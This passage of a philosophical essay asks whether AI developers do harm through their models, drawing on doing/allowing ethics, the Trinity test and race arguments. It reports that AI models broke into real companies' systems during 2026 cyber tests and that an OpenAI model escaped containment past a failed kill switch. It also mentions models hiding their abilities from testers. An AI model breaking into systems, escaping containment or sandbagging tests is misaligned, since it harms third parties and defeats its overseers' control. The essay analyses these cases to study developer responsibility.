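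The company also cannot rely on the permission to take everyday risks. Unruh limits it to small risks that people could not avoid without losing much of their freedom. She contrasts using household appliances with dropping stones from a balcony for fun, which a person can easily give up. Training one dangerous model is less frivolous than dropping stones, but it is much easier to give up than cooking or driving. The company's best hope is to show that the risk is small.

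### The Faust parameter and repeated risks

Häggström would not object to a taxi driver's maneuver or a new AI model that had a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of causing disaster. He suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. The limit of acceptable risk must be higher than 10<sup>−30</sup>, but he does not say exactly where it is.

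Whether a risk seems small also depends on whether one considers each person or everyone together. For each person, a one-in-a-million risk of death is about the same as the risk of driving a few hundred miles. Across eight billion people, it means 8,000 expected deaths, as Häggström calculates, and the 1% risk of his drawbridge jump would mean 80 million. The button example suggests that these totals matter. Counting future generations would make them larger still. With the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, a one-in-a-million risk means ten billion expected deaths. But Häggström now considers this an impractical detour, since the risk to people alive today is reason enough to act.

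Aaronson calls his own limit his Faust parameter, and defines it as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions". He wrote that it might be as high as 2%. Häggström treats this as the level of extinction risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. Aaronson's definition is narrower, because it covers risk accepted in exchange for those answers, not for a slightly better chatbot. It is also separate from his estimate of the actual risk, which was also 2%.

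Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If every release has an independent 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of catastrophe is then about 18% after ten releases and just over 50% after 35. Someone who accepts a total risk of 2% over 35 releases could allow each release a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

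The releases would not be independent. If most of the danger comes from a single unknown, such as whether current training methods can produce trustworthy models at all, each harmless release is some evidence that the next will be harmless too, and the total risk grows more slowly. But later models are also more capable, so the risk per release could rise, and an earlier model's good behavior is weak evidence about a far more capable successor. The 35th release is therefore only an illustration. The splitting problem remains because several companies are releasing models, and each can judge its own next release acceptable while nobody tracks the total risk.

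### The Trinity test

Häggström finds a precedent for risking everyone's life. In 1942, physicists working towards the first atomic bomb worried that it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Robert Oppenheimer reported the danger to the physicist Arthur Compton, who was appalled. According to CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), Compton decided that the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not ignite the air or the sea. He later recalled thinking that even slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind.

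His colleagues may not have applied such a strict standard. The historian James Hershberg, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, reports that they put the odds of ignition at 3 in 10 million and found them acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that would have meant roughly 700 expected deaths. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the physicist Hans Bethe as saying that Emil Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Still, *The Trinity Test* describes Enrico Fermi offering bets, shortly before the explosion on July 16, 1945, on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

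In a 1946 report, Konopinski and two colleagues judged it very unlikely that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which described the model as "probably not yet capable of" replicating by itself and gathering resources, and said the risks needed more research. OpenAI released the model anyway. The parallel is slightly inexact because the physicists published their caveat after the Trinity test, though they had done the main calculations before it.

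The physicists were in one respect better placed than AI developers are, because they could calculate from known physics whether burning nitrogen would lose heat faster than it produced it. Developers have no comparable calculation and rely largely on tests. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a sufficiently clever model might hide its abilities during testing. The first atomic explosion also largely settled the physicists' question, but developers face theirs again with each more capable model.

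### Who has to show that the risk is small

Estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson reports that people who expect disaster tend to put its probability between 10% and 95%, while he guesses that most of his other friends would say about 0.1%. He jokes that he got his own estimate of 2% by taking the geometric mean of 50% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of those numbers is about 25%, so two people who average the same estimates can get results that differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on which mean they use.

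Disagreement of this kind does not favor the company. Suppose its managers are 90% confident that the optimists are right and the risk is 0.1%, but see a 10% chance that a pessimist who puts it at 20% is right. Their overall estimate should be about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the pessimist's figure. They need evidence strong enough to all but rule out the higher estimates, not just reasons to find the optimists more convincing.

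Häggström thinks that before developers release a model, they should have to show convincingly that the risk is small. The doctrine supports him. A driver who sees a tarpaulin on the road that might have somebody under it has to stop and look, and people who object to her driving over it do not have to prove that anyone is there. The dentist can more reasonably ask for evidence before paying to prevent a disaster that may never come. Developers also know their own models best, so they are usually in the best position to provide the evidence. Even if they met this burden, they would still be imposing a risk on people who had not consented to it.

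Developers could object that nobody can prove a new technology safe, so the demand amounts to a ban. That objection would be fair against Compton's standard, if he really meant that disaster had to be impossible. It is less convincing against a demand to keep the risk below a stated level, totalled over a series of releases, and to say in advance what evidence would show this. METR's agreement in 2026 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low suggests that developers can sometimes persuade outsiders, but "low" could describe a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million.

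## Whether developers do the harm their AI systems cause

AI companies do not plan to cause mass deaths. If people lose control of a model, the managers who had it trained will not have chosen what it does next. If a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen, the terrorist decides to kill, probably in breach of the company's terms of service. In both cases, something the company did not choose happens between the training and the deaths, so the company can say that it made the deaths possible but did not cause them in the way that a killer does.

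### Acting through a machine

Quinn thought that a person who stays still can do harm through an object. In his example, a train is carrying you to rescue five people when you see a man trapped on the track. You could pull the cord to stop the train, but by the time anyone had freed him it would be too late for the five, so you stay in your seat. Quinn holds that you kill the man, because the train is under your control and you want it to keep going, which makes it your agent. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that he would say you merely let the man die if you had some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it.

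A company that watched its model attack a hospital's computers, and let it continue because the results were useful, would be in the position of the passenger in Quinn's train example. This would not be true of a company that had lost control of its model, because it would want to stop the model but couldn't. But Quinn needed his rule about the train only for people who do nothing. Training and deploying a model are actions, so on his account they can count as doing harm even if the company never wanted the result.

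Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), doubts that control and intention determine whether someone does harm or only allows it. Suppose a log is rolling towards my enemy and I could block it with a large stone, but I don't because I want him hurt. I have behaved badly, but I have only allowed the harm. If instead my car skids towards a pedestrian and I am too frightened to swerve, I count as doing harm when I hit them, even though I didn't intend to. Woollard's explanation is that we treat a car as an extension of its driver's body.

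In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard thinks that our existing ideas may not settle whether a driverless car's designers, owner or passengers count as doing what the car does, and that societies may have to agree on a convention. She rules out only the answer that the constraint against doing harm does not apply at all. In her Hospital Trolley case, a trolley is taking a passenger to the hospital when the driver sees an innocent person trapped on the track. The driver must stop rather than crush that person, even though the passenger will die if he does. Woollard then replaces the trolley with a driverless car on a narrow road. The car should stop too, and the simplest explanation is that driving on would be a kind of doing harm. Woollard credits Kamm with an earlier version of this case.

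The case shows how the car should behave, but not who has killed the pedestrian if it drives on. When a frontier model causes harm, the developer is the most obvious candidate for having done it. The developer chose the training, the tests and the safeguards, and it often keeps running the model for its customers, whereas a carmaker hands over the car. A critic might object that a strict duty should not depend on a convention that nobody has adopted yet. Woollard replies that we may also count ordinary drivers as doing harm partly by convention, and that they do harm all the same. Some conventions are also better than others. If a machine could kill thousands of people without anyone counting as having done harm, the victims would lose the protection the doctrine exists to give them.

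### Whether the model is an agent

Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whose work Woollard discusses, argue that autonomous machines are more like earthquakes than people, because intentional action requires consciousness and machines lack it. On this view, a model's behavior does not separate its developer from the victims, just as a boulder's rolling does not separate the person who pushed it from the people it hits.

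The philosopher Christian List disagrees. He thinks that machines could make moral judgments and be responsible for what they do, as companies can. Even if he is right, the developer of a present model is more like an employer whose staff injure someone in the course of their work than like the parents of a murderer, who have not killed anyone. The developer trains the model towards chosen targets, tests the result and sells its labor by the hour, which parents do not do with a child. If a model had formed its aims over years of independent life, its developer could more plausibly claim, as the parents can, that it did not do the harm itself.

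Sven Nyholm, another philosopher Woollard draws on, suggests that machines act under supervision as long as people can adjust them and switch them off, and that the supervisors are then responsible. A company would not escape responsibility by building a model it cannot switch off, because it had control over the choice to build and run the model that way.

Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, considers the victims of driverless cars and autonomous weapons, which can act independently but have no moral duties. If only someone with duties can violate a right, a person killed by one of these machines seems to have suffered bad luck, like someone struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. Eggert finds this unsatisfying and suggests that we may need a third category, "autonomising", alongside doing and allowing harm. It would carry the moral weight of doing harm while still distinguishing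 what we do from what merely happens.

The new category would make little difference to the case against developers, because a duty as weighty as the duty not to do harm is just as strict under another name. Eggert also considers tracing responsibility to human fault. Someone who deploys a system may be reckless if they know it might cause wrongful harm, or negligent if they don't. Developers who have published warnings about their own products would find it hard to claim ignorance. Eggert worries that this approach understates how far a system's actions are its own. But she also argues that people should not hand moral decisions to agents that cannot want to do the right thing. If she is right, a model's independence does not excuse its developer, because handing such decisions to the model is part of the complaint against the developer.

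*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Kamm's view that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can. Reasons for the doctrine that come from the victim therefore still apply when the killer is a machine, but reasons that come from the agent's personal point of view may not, since a machine without experiences has no such point of view. Woollard similarly argues that a driverless car with no passengers, unlike a human bystander, needs no freedom to refuse help, and that regulators could require it to prevent deaths whenever possible. A developer likewise cannot claim for its model the dentist's freedom to stand by.

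### Keeping a tiger

Eggert quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan's remark that neither a falling boulder nor a charging tiger can violate a right. But a person who brings a tiger into town can, and the law has long dealt with such people. Under England's Animals Act 1971, anyone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, however careful they were. Keepers of dogs and other ordinary animals are liable in this way only if they knew the animal had a dangerous trait. A keeper whose tiger escapes remains its keeper until someone else takes it over. American courts also hold the owners of wild animals liable without proof of carelessness.

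These rules support the view that a keeper remains linked to the people an animal hurts, even if the animal is unpredictable or the keeper has lost control of it. A developer's link is closer in one respect, because the developer also designed the model. But liability mainly determines who pays, and a zoo that has to pay for an injury may have done nothing wrong by keeping tigers. The comparison is therefore much more help in deciding whose harm it is than in deciding whether anyone may run the risk. It also leaves open whether a given model is more like a tiger or a dog. If it is more like a dog, much depends on what its developer has learned about how it tends to behave.

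### When a person misuses the model

There is a stronger case that a terrorist who uses a model to kill breaks the chain between the developer's behavior and the deaths. Someone who sells a kitchen knife does not stab the person whom the buyer later murders. But under Woollard's definition, people do harm if an unbroken chain of suitable facts, mostly facts about what happened rather than what did not, runs from their behavior to the injury. Such a chain runs from the sale through the buyer's decision to the stabbing. Taken literally, the definition implies that the shopkeeper kills the victim, so it needs a further rule about other people's free choices. With that rule, the terrorist does the harm and the developer enables it by supplying the means.

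A model can do far more of the work than a knife can. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how the company detected and stopped a group misusing its model. If a model only answers a question that a textbook could answer, its developer is close to a shopkeeper who sells a knife. If the model carries out part of an attack while running on the developer's computers, the developer is more like a taxi company whose driverless car takes a gunman from one victim to the next. The gunman is a murderer, but the company's car is also taking part, and the company could have stopped it.

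Developers also know more about likely misuse than most shopkeepers do. Anthropic considered its safeguards generally effective but acknowledged that criminals continually look for ways around them. A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot tell in advance which of them will try to build a weapon, but it can be confident that somebody will. That makes it much harder for the company to treat the misuse as a surprise. Even so, the claim that the developer *does* the harm is weaker for misuse than for loss of control, and weakest where the model contributed only information.

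### The break-ins of 2026

Several real incidents fall between the two routes, because the models had been told to attack but attacked the wrong targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. The testers had asked each model to break into a fictional target and find hidden data. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which it had found in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious.

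Other developers had similar problems. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

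Anthropic's reports show what each party contributed. Anthropic trained the models and, to measure what they could do, ran them without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Its prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the test environments. In one of them, it gave the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. A misunderstanding between the two firms left the internet connection open. Anthropic acknowledged that either firm could have caught the mistake by checking the connections or reading the logs more carefully.

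The models then behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while still describing its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded its target was real. This may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

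Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. By September, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 behaved much the same when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, and that it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, although they never pursued any goal beyond the task.

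Anthropic bears responsibility under either diagnosis. If the models simply believed what their prompts said, Anthropic and Irregular are to blame for the false information. If the models were also reckless, that trait came from Anthropic's training, even though the company could not find a single root cause. Neither explanation puts an independent wrongdoer between the company and the organizations its models attacked. The change of diagnosis mainly affects how much of the responsibility Irregular shares, because the testers did not train the models.

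Anthropic said that many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to run an investigation, though it doesn't imply that nobody else was at fault. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this serious, so the first break-ins look more like negligence than recklessness. A similar break-in now would be harder to describe as mere negligence.

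Testers played a larger part in a separate case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. Because the institute was running the model and had chosen to connect it to the internet, it was closer than Irregular to the position of a driver, although Anthropic had made the model.

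### Failing to stop a harm one has started

A company that builds and runs a model may also have a chance to intervene later. In Poisoner, a case devised by the philosopher Jason Hanna, a woman has put poison in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him now. Unruh uses this case in *Letting Climate Change* (2021) to show that failing to stop a harm one has set in motion is neither simply doing harm nor simply allowing it.

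If the woman can either warn the man or save two strangers from drowning, it seems she should warn him. Yet if somebody else had poisoned the tea, she should save the two. Letting her own victim die is therefore harder to justify than letting other people die. In another version, two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger who is trapped on the road. It seems wrong to drive on. But if failing to warn them were as bad as killing them, it might be right, because she would have to choose between killing one person and killing two. Letting her victims die is therefore easier to justify than killing someone now.

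Ingmar Persson, who raised the same problem independently of Poisoner, doubts that anyone can defend both judgments. He asks why what a person does now should matter more than what they did this morning. He also sees something self-indulgent in caring more about one's own victims than about other people's, as if the point were to avoid guilt oneself.

Unruh counts the woman's silence as allowing harm, but adds that people have special obligations to those they have wronged by putting them in danger. The woman owes the warning to the man, so her concern for him need not be concern for her own record. This obligation puts him ahead of strangers, but it does not permit her to kill anyone. Hanna had already rejected a similar explanation because it seems to cover only past wrongs. He imagines someone who will become violent while sleepwalking unless she buys an expensive drug. She should buy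 it even if the money could prevent more harm elsewhere, although she has not wronged anybody yet.

Unruh replies that we also have obligations to people whom we can foresee wronging. Someone prone to drunk driving should book a taxi before going out, even if donating the fare would save a life. The obligation also does not depend on blame. If someone else had put arsenic in a jar labeled sugar, the woman would still have to hurry back once she found out.

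An AI company that released a model in good faith and then discovered a dangerous flaw would be in the same position as the woman with the mislabeled jar. It would be obliged to fix the flaw, even if the money would save more lives in a malaria program. But it could not do new harm to make up for the old. A developer might argue that it has to build a more powerful model to defend people against the ones it has already released. If the new model would seriously endanger others, building it would be like driving over the stranger to reach the teapot.

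### Past emissions and released models

Unruh extends the argument to climate change. A government that has funded coal-fired power stations must do more than keep its later emissions low, because the carbon is still in the air. If it does nothing about the effects, it lets itself do harm. An agent can do this only if it is powerful enough to affect the outcome and remains the same agent over time, even if its members change. In another of her examples, a city council buys cheap, faulty switches for its railway and years later fails to replace them. The council lets itself do harm, whereas a pressure group that could have campaigned for new switches only allows the harm.

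An AI developer resembles the council. Its obligations for an old model continue under a new chief executive, and a promise to train nothing more dangerous does not fix the models already in use. An outside campaigner who knows about a flaw in one of those models is more like the pressure group.

The comparison with Poisoner understates many developers' part in the harm, however. The woman poisons the tea once, whereas a company that offers a model over the internet runs it again for every request. For Foot, keeping a harmful sequence going is a way of doing harm, so a company that knows its model is dangerous and keeps running it is still doing harm. Fixing, restricting or withdrawing the model is then a way of ceasing to do harm. Poisoner fits better when stopping is no longer enough to prevent the harm, for example because thieves have copied the model, its weights have been published,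 or a user already has instructions for a weapon.

Withdrawing a model may also hurt people who have come to depend on it, such as patients at a hospital that uses it to read scans. On Kamm's account, patients who depend on the company's help have a weaker claim than people whom the model might kill. The patients' claim is still a good reason to restrict the dangerous uses first where that would work, and to give the hospital notice where there is time.

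### OpenAI's autumn pause

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to stop training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, and that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. This pause was separate from the slowdown that Heath (2026) reported on August 18 in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day as Heath's report, cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

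Dealing with the escaped model was like warning the man about the tea, because OpenAI had created the danger. It could not have left the problem to others on the grounds that they were equally able to solve it. The failed kill switch would also have been a poor excuse, since it was part of the system OpenAI had built. Suspending the other training runs, by contrast, prevented new dangers from OpenAI's own work. The ordinary duty not to do harm is enough to explain why a company should do that when it discovers that it cannot reliably contain its models, even if the pause is expensive.

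Resuming training on October 1 was a new act that needed its own justification. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training had no live internet access and that a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures make the restart easier to defend than it would have been on September 21. But they mainly reduce the chance that a model will escape during training, and OpenAI trains its models in order to release them.

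## The reply that someone else would build it anyway

An AI company can admit that its models might cause a catastrophe, and that it would be responsible if they did, but still deny that stopping would help anyone, because its rivals would carry on. If those rivals are less careful, its departure would leave everyone in more danger. A passage attributed to Anthropic, which the commenter kouteiheika quoted on a technology forum, describes the company's work as a "calculated bet" of this kind, on the grounds that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be among the leaders.

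This is the best defense a developer has. An arms dealer who says the buyer would have gone elsewhere claims only that the sale makes no difference, while the careful company claims to make things better. The company also isn't asking some people to risk their lives for the benefit of others, because the people it endangers are the same people it hopes to protect.

### A dispute on LessWrong

In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Samin, a campaigner, urged Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to their chief executive on politics. He argued that keeping the company at the frontier did more harm than good. One commenter asked what would follow if someone at Anthropic put the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic built human-level AI, and at 30% if another company did.

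The main argument that followed was between Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, and Neel Nanda, who led a safety research team at Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's competitors. Nanda argued that a company could be right to build dangerous AI if doing so made extinction less likely overall, though he was not defending everything Anthropic had done.

Pace thought nobody may build a "doomsday machine", and that the rule still applies when other people break it. If several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. You also may not kill one of an assassin's two intended victims in exchange for the assassin's promise to spare the other. Pace agreed that results are what matter in the end, but he thought people get better results by keeping to such rules, because they are bad at predicting the effects of breaking the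 rules.

Nanda replied that if you don't murder someone, that person normally stays alive, but if you don't build advanced AI, somebody else may build it and everyone may die anyway. He thought the word "murder" hid this difference. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness because it lowers the patient's overall chance of dying. Although Nanda thought nuclear weapons were terrible, he did not want countries to give them up while their enemies kept them.

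The surgery example is less helpful to AI companies than it looks. Pace pointed out that surgeons need the patient's consent. They may operate without it if the patient is unconscious, but the people AI threatens are awake. The surgeon is also treating the illness, whereas an AI company adds another source of the same danger in the hope of making the existing sources less dangerous.

Pace was less sure about nuclear weapons. He thought that unilateral disarmament might be right and that a country should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm. Another participant argued more convincingly that nuclear weapons protect their owners by deterring attack, so once both sides have them, neither wants to use them. By contrast, having a powerful model does not keep a rival's model from going wrong, and a company makes money from its own model only by using it.

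Pace described a company he might find "only morally murky". It would announce loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine and lobby the public to shut down the whole industry, itself included. Nanda took this to mean that they agreed in principle and differed only on how good a company's reasons had to be. A third participant disagreed, saying that the announcement was more like asking for consent than producing a better forecast, and that it would also show the company was trying to end the race it used as an excuse.

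### Franz and Sassan

Philosophers have tested the same excuse on much simpler cases. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes one by Howard-Snyder, in which Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Howard-Snyder used the case against the theory that people merely allow a harm if it would have happened without them. That theory implies that Franz merely allowed the death, but he obviously killed the victim. She added that Hans's presence "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

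In her other case, an assassin called Sassan is preparing to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor himself if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this, and knows he could shoot Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so Bennett's theory seems to count him as allowing it. Yet Howard-Snyder thought it impossible to find a clearer case of killing.

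A company whose model killed people would therefore have done harm even if a rival was about to release a similar model. Sassan's case also suggests that a company that blames its rivals should have to say what it has done to restrain them. Sassan could have saved Victor by stopping Baxter, so it was not enough for him to point out that Baxter was there.

But neither Franz nor Sassan made his victim better off, whereas the careful company claims to make people better off. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses a case closer to the company's in *What Deontological Bars?* He asks whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as your average coworker. The prisoners would be better off if you took the job, but many people think nobody should take it.

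Alexander suggested that we should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the rule against it has broken down so badly that following it means losing to people who don't. On this view, Ukraine may keep its army, although the world would be better with no armies. He concluded that people may also support the most responsible AI company, since tens of thousands already work for AI companies. However, he noticed that his reasoning would also allow someone to become the slightly less brutal guard.

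Ukraine's army protects people from an attacker, whereas the guard only takes the place of someone more brutal. An AI company would be more like the army if its models helped people detect and block attacks by other models, and more like the guard if its main achievement was building a dangerous model first.

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that these rules apply only to people who believe their actions are likely to cause great harm. This might excuse an engineer who sincerely thinks that AI is safe, but not a company whose defense starts from the assumption that AI is dangerous. Being right that its rivals would build AI anyway does not excuse the company either, since Sassan was also right about Baxter.

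### When everyone's risk goes down

Suppose that if the company stays out of the race, its rivals have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the company joins, the rivals' chance falls to 12%, but the company's own models have a 6% chance of causing one. The two outcomes can't both happen, so the total risk is 18%. These figures are invented, but the company's reply depends on something like them being true.

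With eight billion people alive, the company would save a net 160 million lives on average. It would prevent 640 million expected deaths that its rivals would have caused, and cause 480 million itself. If the people saved and the people killed were different, saving four for every three killed would not come close to justifying the killing, since Foot's driver may not kill one person even to save five. But the man Foot's driver would kill was in no danger until the driver came along. Everyone who faces the company's new 6% risk was already facing a 20% risk, and everyone's chance of survival improves.

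Unruh's principle is that if an act raises nobody's ex ante risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The principle therefore seems to excuse the company, which may treat its choice as one between allowing a 20% risk and allowing an 18% risk, and the smaller risk is clearly better.

Unruh also considers each kind of harm separately. That need not change the result, because dying because of one company's model seems to be the same kind of harm as dying because of another's. The company would lose the excuse if, for example, it made loss of control less likely but biological attacks more likely.

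The case of Franz shows that the principle cannot be right as it stands. His victim was already certain to be tortured to death, and Franz could not have prevented this by staying at home, so he raised nobody's risk. The principle therefore implies that his reason not to torture the victim was no stronger than a reason not to allow the torture. If Hans had done it instead, he could have said the same about Franz. Whichever of them killed the victim would have escaped the strict rule against doing harm.

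Perhaps Franz acts wrongly because he means to hurt the victim, whereas AI companies don't mean to kill anybody. But suppose instead that Franz owns a factory and empties a tank of toxic gas to avoid paying for its disposal, and the gas kills a man asleep next door. If he hadn't, Hans would have emptied an identical tank at the same moment. Franz has no wish to hurt the man, yet it still seems wrong to kill him to save money.

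We could repair the principle by measuring risk against what would happen if everyone else behaved as they should, but that would make it too strict. Franz's victim would then have been safe without him, and the AI company would be adding a 6% risk where there should have been none. But if terrorists release a virus, doctors may offer a vaccine that very occasionally kills someone, even though the vaccine would only add risk if the virus had never been released.

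The doctors differ from Franz because the vaccine blocks a threat, while Franz carries out the threat in someone else's place. A more plausible version of Unruh's principle would excuse the doctors but not Franz. An AI company may act partly like the doctors and partly like Franz. Its research protects people if it makes rivals' models safer. But if the company only beats a rival to building the dangerous model, it carries out the threat in the rival's place.

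Suppose that three of the eight percentage points by which the rivals' risk falls come from the company's safety research, and the other five come from beating them to dangerous models. The company could then do more good by publishing its research and leaving the race. The total risk would be 17% rather than 18%, and none of it would come from the company. The company might answer that it needs frontier models to do the research, which may be true, but it would have to show that.

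If staying in the race is the best option, the lower total risk is a benefit that the company can set against the 6% risk it imposes. This benefit is easier to accept as a justification than most, because the people at risk receive it themselves. But the company still has its strict duty, and must justify what its own models might do to them.

### What the company would have to show

In the example, the company must reduce its rivals' risk by more than six percentage points just to avoid making things worse. Whether it can do so depends first on whether the rivals would continue. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) connects the habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable with technological determinism, the idea that technology develops along a path that people cannot change. Pace compared the habit to a general saying that war is inevitable and that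 the only question is how quickly it will end, a view that would keep the general from ever taking responsibility for starting one.

The prediction is partly true. OpenAI expects models developed around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. No single company can prevent that by closing. But the leaders may determine how quickly others follow. A participant in Samin's thread gave the example of o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Many people had been experimenting with similar methods, but the participant thought they would not have invested heavily without OpenAI's demonstration. The participant guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later. The effect of only one of them stopping is much harder to predict.

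Pace thought that if even one company gave up a business worth billions because it feared causing human extinction, the public and its rivals' employees would take the danger much more seriously. Another participant, who had stopped advancing AI capabilities about ten years earlier to work on safety, was more doubtful because it was very hard to tell how much difference that had made.

The company also has to show that it is safer than its rivals, and that being safer changes the outcome. As one critic pointed out, the thread's estimates of 15% and 30% would mean that Anthropic halves the risk only if it built the system first and other companies then refrained from building the same thing. Suppose that joining the race raises a company's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and that nobody builds a second system. The total risk then falls by three points, a fifth of the 15-point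 difference between the estimates. If rivals build their own systems later, the benefit may be smaller still. The person who gave the estimates accepted that the net effect was not simply the difference between them, but thought the first company might influence how people used and regulated the technology.

These calculations leave out the company's effect on the pace of the race. Nanda himself thought that Anthropic was speeding up AI development, both through its research and by increasing commercial pressure, and that this was bad. In the earlier example, if the extra competition made rivals cut corners, so that their risk fell to 15% instead of 12%, the total risk would be 21%, and the company would have made everyone less safe even if it was the most careful developer.

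One defender in the thread argued that a careful company probably speeds up safety more than it speeds up AI. In his comparison, raising spending on AI capabilities from $200 billion to $210 billion is a 5% increase, while raising safety spending from $0.1 billion to $1 billion is a tenfold increase. But money is a poor measure of influence if, as another participant claimed, small teams have made many of the most important breakthroughs. One successful product might speed up the race by much more than 5%.

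A company could limit this effect by not trying to lead. One participant suggested that it could match its top competitor's model just after its release and charge slightly less. It would also need to have robust governance and lobby for regulation. The participant thought such a company could race without acting wrongly, but that no existing company fitted the description.

A company also cannot simply trust its own estimates of the risk it creates and its effect on its rivals. Several companies may each believe that they are the careful one, and each has a financial reason to do so. In discussing assassins who think that killing a bad leader would do good, Alexander similarly points out that far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are. A company that relies on this defense should therefore let outsiders examine those estimates and should say in advance what evidence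 would persuade it to leave the race.

### If the companies could stop together

The defense takes the rivals' behavior as given, but a company can try to change it by offering to stop if they do. Suppose that an agreement among the leading developers would cut the total risk to 5%, all of it from developers outside the agreement. The company should then compare its 18% with 5%, not just with 20%. An offer with a one-in-four chance of success would reduce the average risk from 18% to about 15%. The company could keep working while it waited for an answer, so the fear of falling behind would not excuse failing to ask.

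William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, warns against unnecessary races to develop risky technology. A race is unnecessary if everyone in it would rather stop than continue. By late 2026, some of the leading developers were saying something close to that. In June, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist published *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, they called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

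On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to have safeguards in place before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

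If OpenAI means literally that it would rather never build a superintelligence that would take control away from people, it cannot use the replaceability defense for building one, even if a rival is about to. The promise has much less bearing on the models that lead up to superintelligence, and in the same post OpenAI called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

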